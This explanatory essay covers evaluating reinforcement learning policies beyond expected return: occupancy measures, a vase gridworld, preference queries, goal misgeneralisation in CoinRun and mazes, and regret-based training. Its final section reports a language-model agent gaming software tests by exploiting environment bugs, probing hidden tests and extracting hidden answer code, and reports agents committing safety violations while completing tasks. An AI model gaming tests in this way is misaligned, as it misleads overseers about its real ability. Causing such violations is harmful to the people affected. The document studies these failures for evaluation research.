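# Judging reinforcement learning policies by more than their return

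## Policies, returns and when two agents count as equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent tries actions, collects rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more, without being told which actions are correct. Researchers have used the method on games, simulated robots and language models. They usually judge the result by one number, the expected return, which is how much reward the agent collects on average.

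Two agents can finish a task equally fast and equally often while one of them damages the furniture. If the reward function (the rule that assigns the numbers) doesn't penalise the damage, both agents get the same return. A reward function that doesn't capture differences in behaviour that matter to people is *underspecified*. This raises two questions: what besides return should decide whether two agents count as equivalent, and whether human judgement can pick the good agents out of a group that all score well.

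### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An MDP also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

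A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks actions: it gives a probability for each action in each state. Policies of this plain sort are *stationary*, because the probabilities stay the same whatever the time and whatever happened earlier. (Some policies do use memory, and they cause a complication below.) One run of a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the return of a trajectory in the standard way, as the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

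G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + …

The expected return J(π) is the average of G over all the trajectories the policy might produce. An optimal policy attains the highest possible expected return, J\*. Designers usually accept slightly less, and a policy counts as *competent* if its expected return is within a stated margin ε of J\*.

The other object worth having is the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a table of relative frequencies in which later visits weigh less. In symbols:

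d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ is there so that the shares add up to 1. To get from occupancy to expected return, write out the average of G one time step at a time. Step t contributes γᵗ times the reward of each pair (s,a), weighted by the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at that moment. Now collect all the terms that belong to the same pair. The weights on r(s,a) add up to its occupancy, apart from the factor 1 − γ, so

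J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a)

where the sum runs over all pairs (s,a). Conventions differ on the scaling. Karwowski and colleagues leave 1 − γ out of the occupancy, which makes J the bare sum, while Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, keep it in and drop the factor in front of the sum. This matters when someone quotes a margin: with γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.1 on one scale is an ε of 0.01 on the other.

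### A grid with a vase in it

An agent starts at (0,0), one corner of a 4×4 grid, and can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for the move that reaches the opposite corner, (3,3), and 0 for every other move. After arriving, it can only wait, which also earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The shortest routes take six moves, three in each of two directions, in any order, so there are 20 of them. The reward comes on the sixth move and is discounted five times, so each of these routes has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59.

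Suppose cell (1,1) holds a vase that breaks if the agent crosses the cell. There are 2 ways to reach (1,1) on a shortest route and 6 ways to finish from there, so 12 of the 20 shortest routes break the vase. The other 8 go around it, through (0,2) or (2,0). The reward has no term for the vase, so all 20 routes still return 0.59.

Tightening the standard of competence does not help, because no margin, including zero, separates the routes that break the vase from the routes that spare it. A tighter margin can only exclude agents with lower returns. For example, a detour of two extra moves returns 0.9⁷, about 0.48, so a margin of 0.1 excludes any agent that always makes such a detour, while a margin of 0.12 allows it.

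Other papers also use vases as examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase in its path. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) puts the vase on the shortest path of a gridworld, so that sparing it takes extra moves. The return there favours breaking the vase, which is worse than in the 4×4 grid, where the return only fails to rank the routes. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a room in which the operator sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to specify that it should avoid the vase. They argue more generally that agents are indifferent to whatever the designer left out. In one extreme test case, the designer wants the robot to harvest apples but specifies a reward of zero, so every policy is optimal.

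Someone who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for it, but this approach covers only the vases that somebody thought of. A reward of −1 for entering (1,1) lowers the return by 0.9 after discounting, which leaves the 12 bad routes at about −0.31 and the 8 good ones at 0.59.

Instead of writing a reward function, a designer could list a *set of acceptable policies*. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define such a set over deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. In the grid, the set contains every policy that follows one of the 8 routes round the vase. A reward function passes their stricter test if all acceptable policies are exactly optimal and all others are not. Their looser test lets the acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each is within some ε of the best and every other policy does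 worse than all of them. The plain arrival reward fails both tests because it produces a 12-way tie that includes policies that break the vase. The reward with the penalty passes both, though for some sets of acceptable policies no ordinary reward function can pass.

### From identical rules to identical averages

An *equivalence criterion* is a rule that says when two policies count as the same for some purpose. There are four obvious candidates, and for stationary policies in a fixed MDP each implies the next:

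same action probabilities in every state ⇒ same occupancy ⇒ same distribution of returns ⇒ same mean return

None of these implications holds in reverse, and the ways in which they fail are where the interesting differences between agents sit.

Two policies with identical action probabilities produce the same trajectories with the same chances, so their occupancies must match. Going back, one can recover a policy from its occupancy by division:

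π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ d(s,a′)

with the sum running over all actions a′. (*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the correspondence to a theorem in Puterman's textbook on decision processes.) The division works wherever the denominator is above zero, which means in every state the policy ever reaches. In a state it never reaches, the formula reads zero over zero and any behaviour is consistent with the occupancy. So equal occupancy fixes behaviour in all reachable states and leaves the unreachable ones open.

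Many policies can differ only in those open states. A deterministic policy that follows one of the shortest routes passes through six cells before the goal. It can take any of four moves in each of the other nine cells, so 4⁹ = 262,144 different policies share each route and its occupancy. These policies behave identically from the usual start, but can behave differently if the agent starts on a cell off the route.

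Reasonable people can disagree about whether this matters. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, call it unimportant to specify behaviour in states of zero occupancy, since the agent will almost surely never visit them. Shihab and colleagues likewise ask an auditor to identify only a policy's occupancy. That seems right while the agent stays in the environment for which the occupancy was computed, but it stops being right once the start or the floor plan changes.

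A stricter definition of equivalence would require the same internal workings, not just the same action probabilities. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies trained to imitate the same expert data that behaved identically in the task but had different internal representations. Laroche and colleagues instead treat a policy as a black box, whose insides matter only if they show up in behaviour. The black-box view seems sufficient to me for comparing behaviour, since it relies on what an observer could in principle detect. But in the Rashomon experiments, ensembles of these policies could outperform single ones when conditions shifted, which would be hard to explain if the members still acted alike under the new conditions.

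Stationary policies with the same occupancy have the same distribution of returns, because they behave identically in every reachable state and so produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. This can fail for policies with memory. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with a discount factor below 1, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy and so the same mean return, but the two can still produce different trajectories. Their illustration has one state and two actions, which amount to "continue" and "stop". If γ is 0.9, each "continue" gives a reward of 1, and the policy with memory continues exactly once and then stops, its return is always 1. The memoryless policy continues with probability 1/1.9, about 0.53, at every step. Its mean return is also 1, but it stops at once with a return of 0 in about 47% of runs, and its return is 1.9 or more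 in about 28%.

Two policies can also have the same distribution of returns but different occupancies, as the grid shows. A route through the vase and a route round it both return 0.59 every time. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out in *Beyond Expected Return* that when no randomness affects the return, each policy has a single fixed return, so the distribution adds nothing to the mean. But an agent that breaks the vase spends 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.081, of its discounted time on cell (1,1), and an agent that goes round spends none. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two useful directions, wherever both are open, also returns 0.59, but it breaks the vase half the time and has an occupancy of about 0.04 on cell (1,1).

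Occupancy separates the good routes from the bad, but it also separates the 8 good routes from one another, even though nobody minds which of those the agent takes. The owner of the vase wants something closer to "same occupancy on the cells I care about", which requires knowing which cells those are.

Two policies can have the same mean return but different distributions of returns. For example, if one policy always returns 10 and another returns 0 or 20 with equal probability, both have a mean of 10. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same observation about single actions, which can have equal expected returns and very different risk profiles. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats the expectation as one choice of statistic among several. Flageat and colleagues compare two robots with equal expected returns. One cooks a superb breakfast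 on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, while the other cooks a decent breakfast every day.

Their remedy is to score a policy by its mean minus α times its spread, where the user picks α. With the standard deviation as the measure of spread and α = 0.5, the certain policy scores 10 and the coin-toss policy 5. Flageat and colleagues prefer the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their own median, because it is robust to a few outliers. But if the robot's superb breakfasts all score the same, 85% of mornings lie at distance zero from the median, so the measure is zero despite the burnt eggs on other mornings. For rare disasters, the standard deviation or a measure based only on the worst runs seems better.

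### Returns that nearly match

Trained policies hardly ever have exactly the same mean return, but treating them as equivalent when their mean returns are within ε of each other does not give an equivalence relation. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an equivalence relation must be reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x) and transitive (if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z), and that it then splits a set into separate classes. If three policies have mean returns of 10, 9.6 and 9.2, and ε is 0.5, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are 0.8 apart, so transitivity fails. A long enough chain of such matches can connect an excellent policy to a useless one.

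Rounding fixes this, but it can separate policies with similar returns. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restores transitivity in the same way when grouping states by value, by dividing the scale into bins. With bins of width 0.5 counted from zero, the policies with returns of 10 and 9.6 fall in different bins, while policies with returns of 9.9 and 9.5 share one, even though both pairs differ by 0.4.

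The criterion "within ε of the best" avoids the difficulty because it compares every policy with the fixed number J\* rather than with its neighbours. Policies that meet this criterion form the set of competent policies. If the best achievable return is 10, the policies at 10 and 9.6 are competent and the policy at 9.2 is not. Any two competent policies are also within ε of each other, since both returns lie between J\* − ε and J\*, but they need not be equivalent in any other sense.

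Near-ties are also far more robust than exact ties. The 20-way tie in the grid depends on a very symmetrical reward, and adding a tiny random bonus to each cell would typically leave a single best route. Near-ties survive such changes because of the geometry that Karwowski and colleagues describe. The possible occupancies form a convex solid, and the expected return is a linear function on it. For the grid, this solid has 45 dimensions (15 cells before the goal, times one less than the number of moves). For any ε above zero, the competent policies fill a region of the solid with all 45 dimensions, so they can differ in many ways at once. Shihab and colleagues study how hard it gets to tell them apart.

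### Asking a person which is better

A person may be able to choose among competent policies when their returns don't distinguish them. In a *preference query*, someone judges which of two behaviours is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), the person watches two clips of one or two seconds each, then picks one, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. The researchers discard the pairs that the person can't compare.

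Learning anything from the answers takes some assumption about how they depend on what the person values. The standard choice model says that a person prefers behaviour x to behaviour y with probability

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(x) − G(y))))

G is the return under the person's own reward function, which nobody has written down, and β measures how reliably the person's answers follow that return. At β = 0 the person picks either behaviour with equal probability, and at a very large β they almost always pick the one with the higher return. Christiano and colleagues use β = 1 with no discounting within a clip, and they trace the model to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings corresponding to a chance of winning.

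The model needs no threshold for near-ties. With β = 1, a person prefers a return of 10 to one of 9.6 about 60% of the time, and to one of 9.2 about 69% of the time. Small differences therefore give noisy answers, but enough repeated comparisons can still show which return is higher.

In the grid example, the choice probability depends on whose reward goes into the formula. If the person cares only about arrival, any two of the 20 routes tie, the probability is one half whatever β is, and the query is useless. If the person counts entering the vase's cell as −1, the gap between a good route and a bad one is 0.9. The person then picks the good route 71% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5, so the answers provide information that the designer's reward function lacked.

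Only differences in G enter the formula, so adding a constant to the return of every behaviour changes nothing. Neither does doubling all returns and halving β. The answers therefore cannot determine the zero point or the scale of a person's reward, so Christiano and colleagues normalise the rewards they infer. In the formula, the predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in return grows, but real people occasionally slip even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore also assume that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Without an allowance like this, one careless click on an easy pair would be strong evidence against the correct reward function.

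Comparisons of single clips also fail to capture the spread of a policy's returns. Suppose a person compares one run of the policy that always returns 10 with one run of the policy that returns 0 or 20, where these figures are the person's own G. Half the time the comparison is 10 against 0, and half the time it is 10 against 20. The probabilities of picking the first policy in these two cases add up to 1, so on average the person picks each policy half the time, for every β. To ask about the gamble itself, someone would have to show many runs of each policy together, and the formula would then need a rule for scoring a batch of runs.

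## Agents that score alike in training and pursue different goals elsewhere

Policies with the same occupancy can still behave differently once the environment changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on games in which the source of reward always came with some other feature, such as a fixed position, and then separated the two. The agents still played skillfully but often pursued the wrong goal.

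### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which also ends the episode. In the training version, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 such levels, the agent reached the end competently. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random accessible places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

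The paper graphs the rate of this failure but doesn't give a percentage in the text. For comparison, it also reports how often a policy would hit an invisible coin, since an agent that ignored the coin would still bump into it now and then. The trained agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin seems to have had some influence on it.

"Go to the end" could mean "keep moving right" or "get to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept moving right. The agent's network has two parts: an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the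 actor had learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall, even though the critic had guided the actor's training.

The mazes gave similar results. In the first, a mouse earned its reward by reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was later placed at random, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also tried training with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept using location until the region was quite large.

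In the second maze, the rewarded object, a yellow diagonal line, appeared in random places, so the agent could not rely on position to find it. The test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match either the old shape or the old colour. Excluding cases where the line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

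### Why the training return could not separate the goals

Write R for the actual reward in CoinRun, 10 for touching the coin, and R′ for an imaginary reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level. On the training levels, the agent gets to the coin when it gets to the end, so a trajectory has essentially the same return under both. The averages must then match too, for every policy:

J(π) under R = J(π) under R′, on the training levels

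In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end can take the same action in every frame. They therefore can't be told apart by a stricter margin of competence, by another million levels of the same kind, or by occupancy.

This problem differs from the vase example, in which the designer left the vase out of the reward. In CoinRun the reward function is correct, and the failure shows up as a low return when the coin is moved. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that agents with a misspecified reward score well despite behaving badly, while the agents in their experiments score poorly on the reward used to train them.

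They compare the ambiguity to one that arises when researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour. Some reward functions are indistinguishable for harmless reasons, for example because one is double the other. Others, including R and R′, are indistinguishable only because nobody has yet watched the agent in a situation where the optimal action differs between them.

The return in training doesn't distinguish R from R′, so something else must determine which one the agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues expect learning to favour substitutes that are simpler to detect than the intended goal or that occur more often. Keys fit the second description, since the agent collects a key before every chest it opens.

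### Losing the skill or keeping it

When an agent gets stuck or runs into enemies in a new environment, Langosco and colleagues call it a failure of *capability generalisation*. They use *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, and so scores low on the intended one. They consider this potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

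One way to tell the two apart is to compare the probability of the observed trajectories under two explanations. In the first, the agent pursues a goal, and the probability is averaged over all the goals it might have. In the second, the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, and the probability is averaged over such rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if the first explanation gives the higher probability on average and the test reward is low.

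They checked this on a 20×20 grid with trajectories they constructed. One set always took the shortest path to the goal's old location, and another took the shortest path to its current one. The test gave both a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. A third set, which wandered at random until it came across a memorised route, scored 0.07.

So the test detects whether an agent is competent, and only the reward shows whether it is pursuing the right goal. The definition leaves the reader to decide how low the reward has to be, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls it semi-formal for that reason. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it's generally hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals. For CoinRun, they relied on watching what the agent did.

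### Equivalence relative to a class of environments

The case suggests calling two policies equivalent *relative to a class of environments* if they match in every environment in that class. "Match" can mean equal returns, equal occupancies or any other chosen criterion. Adding environments to the class can split a group of equivalent policies but can never merge two groups. The coin-seeker and the end-seeker can be equivalent relative to the training levels, but they are not equivalent relative to levels where the coin can be anywhere.

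A version of the 4×4 grid without the vase shows the size of the effect. The rewarded cell, the target, varies from level to level, and the agent can see where it is. A target-seeker takes a shortest route to the target. A corner-seeker chooses uniformly at random among the 20 shortest routes to (3,3), wherever the target is. With the target at (3,3), both return 0.59. With the target at (3,0), the target-seeker arrives in three moves and returns 0.9², or 0.81. Only one of the corner-seeker's 20 routes crosses (3,0), so its expected return is about 0.04, and it reaches the target only by chance, as an agent does when it hits an invisible coin.

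Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn the difference between these two levels into a definition. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal, meaning a substitute such as "go to the corner":

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *distinguishing*, for a constant C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal.

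The level with the target at (3,3) is non-distinguishing. The level with the target at (3,0) is distinguishing for any C below 0.81, because a policy can reach the corner by a shortest route without touching the target. Only one shortest route to the corner crosses (3,0), but an agent that always took it would collect the full 0.81. A distinguishing level can therefore expose some corner-seekers, but not all of them.

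Averaging over levels can also hide a difference that is obvious on a single level. If 99% of levels have the target at (3,3) and 1% have it at (3,0), the corner-seeker loses only 0.01 × 0.77, or about 0.008, of expected return, so it still counts as competent with a margin of 0.01.

### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

CoinRun and the mazes show that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, but a few games are not enough to show which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for regularities across a population of agents. Their mazes are 8×8 and contain an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The basic version has no other object, so the training return cannot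 show whether the agent is heading for red things, crosses or any object.

Three colours and four shapes make 12 objects, and one agent learned to find each. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced another 96 agents and a total of 108 training histories, or *pipelines*. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

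The agents' choices were fairly coherent, even though nothing in training rewarded one choice over another. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the same kind of choice model that Christiano and colleagues use for people. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence. An agent that had learned to find a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects. An agent that had learned to find a red diamond favoured red objects over diamonds, for which it had only a weak preference. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

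Goals learned early also affected later behavior. An agent trained on the blue diamond and then the red cross still went for diamonds and blue objects. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited its preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on the red diamond and then the red cross had a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker one for crosses, than an agent that started with the red cross. Training order had a large effect in such cases but little effect when the goals had nothing in common.

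Brown and Young explain much of this with a small model they call *latent policy gradients*. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the goal's features equally until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on the red diamond brings red and diamond to 1 each. The red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to each of its features. The agent ends with red at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5, whereas an agent trained only on the red cross would have cross at 1. Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross. If the goals are instead a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features end at 1 in either order.

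The full model also allows agents to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all agents. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They measured its error with a standard distance between predicted and observed probabilities, where zero is a perfect match. On pipelines left out of the fitting, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome is equally likely.

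Uniform guessing is easy to beat, so comparing the model with weaker versions of itself is more informative. A version given only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, while one given all the stages but not their order had an error of 0.155. Including everything the agent had learned to find therefore reduced the error considerably, while including the order helped little on average. The model also generalized to longer training histories, predicting agents with two stages of training with an error of 0.185 after being fitted only to agents with one.

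Brown and Young report that the model picked the favoured object correctly in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when they excluded episodes where the agent reached neither object. They tested the model on the same agents they had fitted it to, so both figures probably overstate its accuracy a little. The study also used only one network design, one kind of maze and one training run per pipeline. Without repeated runs, it can't show directly how much two agents with an identical history would differ.

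### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If ordinary levels can't be used to tell the goals apart, one remedy is to add levels that can. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how small that share can get, and whether a training method could find the useful levels by itself.

They first consider training that finds a policy within ε of the best average return, where returns lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some policy meets this standard yet pursues the proxy goal wherever the goals conflict. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most the share of distinguishing levels. If that share is 1% in training and 100% after deployment, a policy can be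 within 0.01 of the best in training and more than C below the best after deployment. The theorem shows only that such policies exist; whether training finds one depends on the learning method.

Their alternative is to minimise the largest *regret*. The regret of a policy on a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own, and the objective is

minimise over π: max over levels θ of [J\*(θ) − J(π,θ)]

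An adversary could keep choosing the levels where the agent's return falls furthest below the best achievable return, a gap called regret. A mouse that always runs to the corner would then face mazes with the cheese elsewhere until it stopped doing so. Choosing levels by regret works better than choosing those with the lowest return, because the lowest returns may come from mazes that no policy can solve. Regret is zero on those mazes, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

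Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the available levels. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and on any average of levels. The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, because there may then be no policy that does well on all levels.

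The experiments used three small maze games. In one the cheese is usually in the corner, in another it is usually on a dish, and the third is a version of keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and the agents were then tested on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mix, needed a share of about 10% in the corner and keys games and about 1% in the dish game. Below those shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. The 2% share that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

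The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. The simpler one can only reuse levels that have already appeared, while the more flexible one also makes small random edits to them. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with a share of 1%, and some with less. The editing method did best when a separate algorithm gave it the exact best return for each level. With those returns, it generalised well in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

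Outside such small games, researchers usually can't compute the best possible return. Instead, they estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has achieved there. In the keys game, chests were scarce and the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance, so its highest return was a poor estimate of the best possible one. The editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. In the corner game, even some of the more successful policies failed when the cheese was in certain positions. The regret methods also took about twice as long to run.

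### Whether more varied training is enough

These results give some support to the view that goal misgeneralisation simply results from too little variety in training. The problem mostly goes away when the coin is moved in a few levels. Where levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy are rare, an adversary can make them common without anyone specifying which proxy to look for.

Procgen's designers varied the CoinRun levels to stop agents from memorising them. The 100,000 training levels differed in layout and obstacles, but not in the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues list diversity among the conditions for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that trains on too few situations learns a fixed sequence of moves and fails elsewhere. An agent trained on varied levels with the coin always in one place becomes good at reaching that place, even when the coin is somewhere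 else.

If a simulator has only a few settings, designers can reasonably vary all of them without knowing which difference matters, but someone still has to list the settings. In the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the random edits could move walls and the mouse's starting point but never the cheese, so when the share of distinguishing levels was 0%, the method had none to use. It succeeded at 0% only in a variant whose edits could create such levels. The group's guarantee also covers only levels that the simulator can produce. Brown and Young's model might help a designer decide which differences to vary first, but it predicts choices between colours and shapes that the researchers had listed beforehand.

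Adding more varied levels doesn't settle what to reward in them. In CoinRun this is easy, because a coin is worth 10 wherever it lies. In the maze with the yellow line, the designer could add levels with a red line and a yellow gem, but would then have to decide which of the two the agent should fetch. Until then, neither choice is a mistake and regret is undefined. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the levels that distinguish the goals, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these corner cases. The vase grid rewards only arrival, so breaking the vase incurs zero regret, and an adversary searching for high regret would never select a level because the agent breaks the vase there.

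The designer may not foresee these choices, but a person who sees a red line next to a yellow gem can say which one they meant. One approach therefore lets an agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations. Another learns several reward hypotheses that all fit the CoinRun training levels and has a person choose among them.

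## Language-model agents that complete tasks by unacceptable means

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in three ways from one set of runs, depending on how it treated cheating. The result was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

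METR tested the model as a *language-model agent*, a program in which a language model takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and picks the next action. Such an agent also follows a policy, and people usually judge it by its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. This rate serves the same purpose as expected return does for the agents in the grid and the mazes.

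### Three time horizons from one set of runs

A 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can run for that long, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length, so a strong model's estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks.

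METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

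Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, passes by cheating four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Judged on this task alone, the agent's horizon would appear to be below 16 hours by the first count and above 16 hours by the other two.

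METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. The one above 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 71-hour figure discards the cheating runs, which left no data for several informative long tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Discarding these runs also makes an agent look better if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. The 11.3-hour figure has a narrower interval, 5 to 40 hours, but it depends on METR detecting the cheating. It also counts a task as failed when the model cheats, even if the model could have solved it honestly. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

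The lowest and highest figures also answer different questions. Someone who wants to hand over a task and have it done as asked should look at the 11.3 hours, while the figure above 270 hours describes what the agent can get past the grader. METR itself relied on other evidence, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

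This cheating is more like the broken vase than the missed coin. It appeared without any change to the environment, because the agent could pass the ordinary tests by means they did not penalise.

### Successes that come with a safety violation

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, looked at a wider range of agents and recorded two things about each run: whether the agent completed the task, and whether it triggered a safety risk on the way. They started with ordinary tasks from existing simulators and had GPT-5 add risks to them, such as a chance to leak confidential data. The users in these tasks have no bad intentions and nobody else interferes. The 1,312 tasks fall into four environments:

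- working copies of websites, including an online shop and a forum
- an emulated Android phone
- a simulated robot, for which the model plans steps such as picking up an object or opening a container
- a simulated robot arm, which the model moves directly

Li and colleagues report on 13 agents, but they count GPT-5 three times because it appears in three environments. These are five of the 13 results, as percentages of tasks:

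| Agent and environment | Completed, safe | Completed, unsafe | Failed, safe | Failed, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, websites | 9.6 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5, phone | 17.3 | 6.7 | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5, robot planning | 24.8 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 28.6 |
| RoboBrain2.0, robot planning | 19.9 | 35.4 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, robot arm | 35.2 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 25.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT had the highest rate of safely completed tasks, at 35.2%. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of any agent, about 66% in robot planning, but 62% of those successes involved a violation. On the websites and in robot planning, every agent triggered a safety risk in more than half of the tasks it completed.

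Checking only the final state of the environment would miss many of these violations. In robot planning, Li and colleagues separated the safety conditions that apply during a task from those that apply at the end. One version of the Qwen3-VL model met 74% of the conditions at the end but only 9% of those during the task.

The rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues built every task around a risk. GPT-5 wrote the risks, helped to judge the runs and was also one of the agents tested. The four percentages printed for OpenVLA, another robot-arm model, add up to 130, apparently because of a misprint in the share of unsafe failures.

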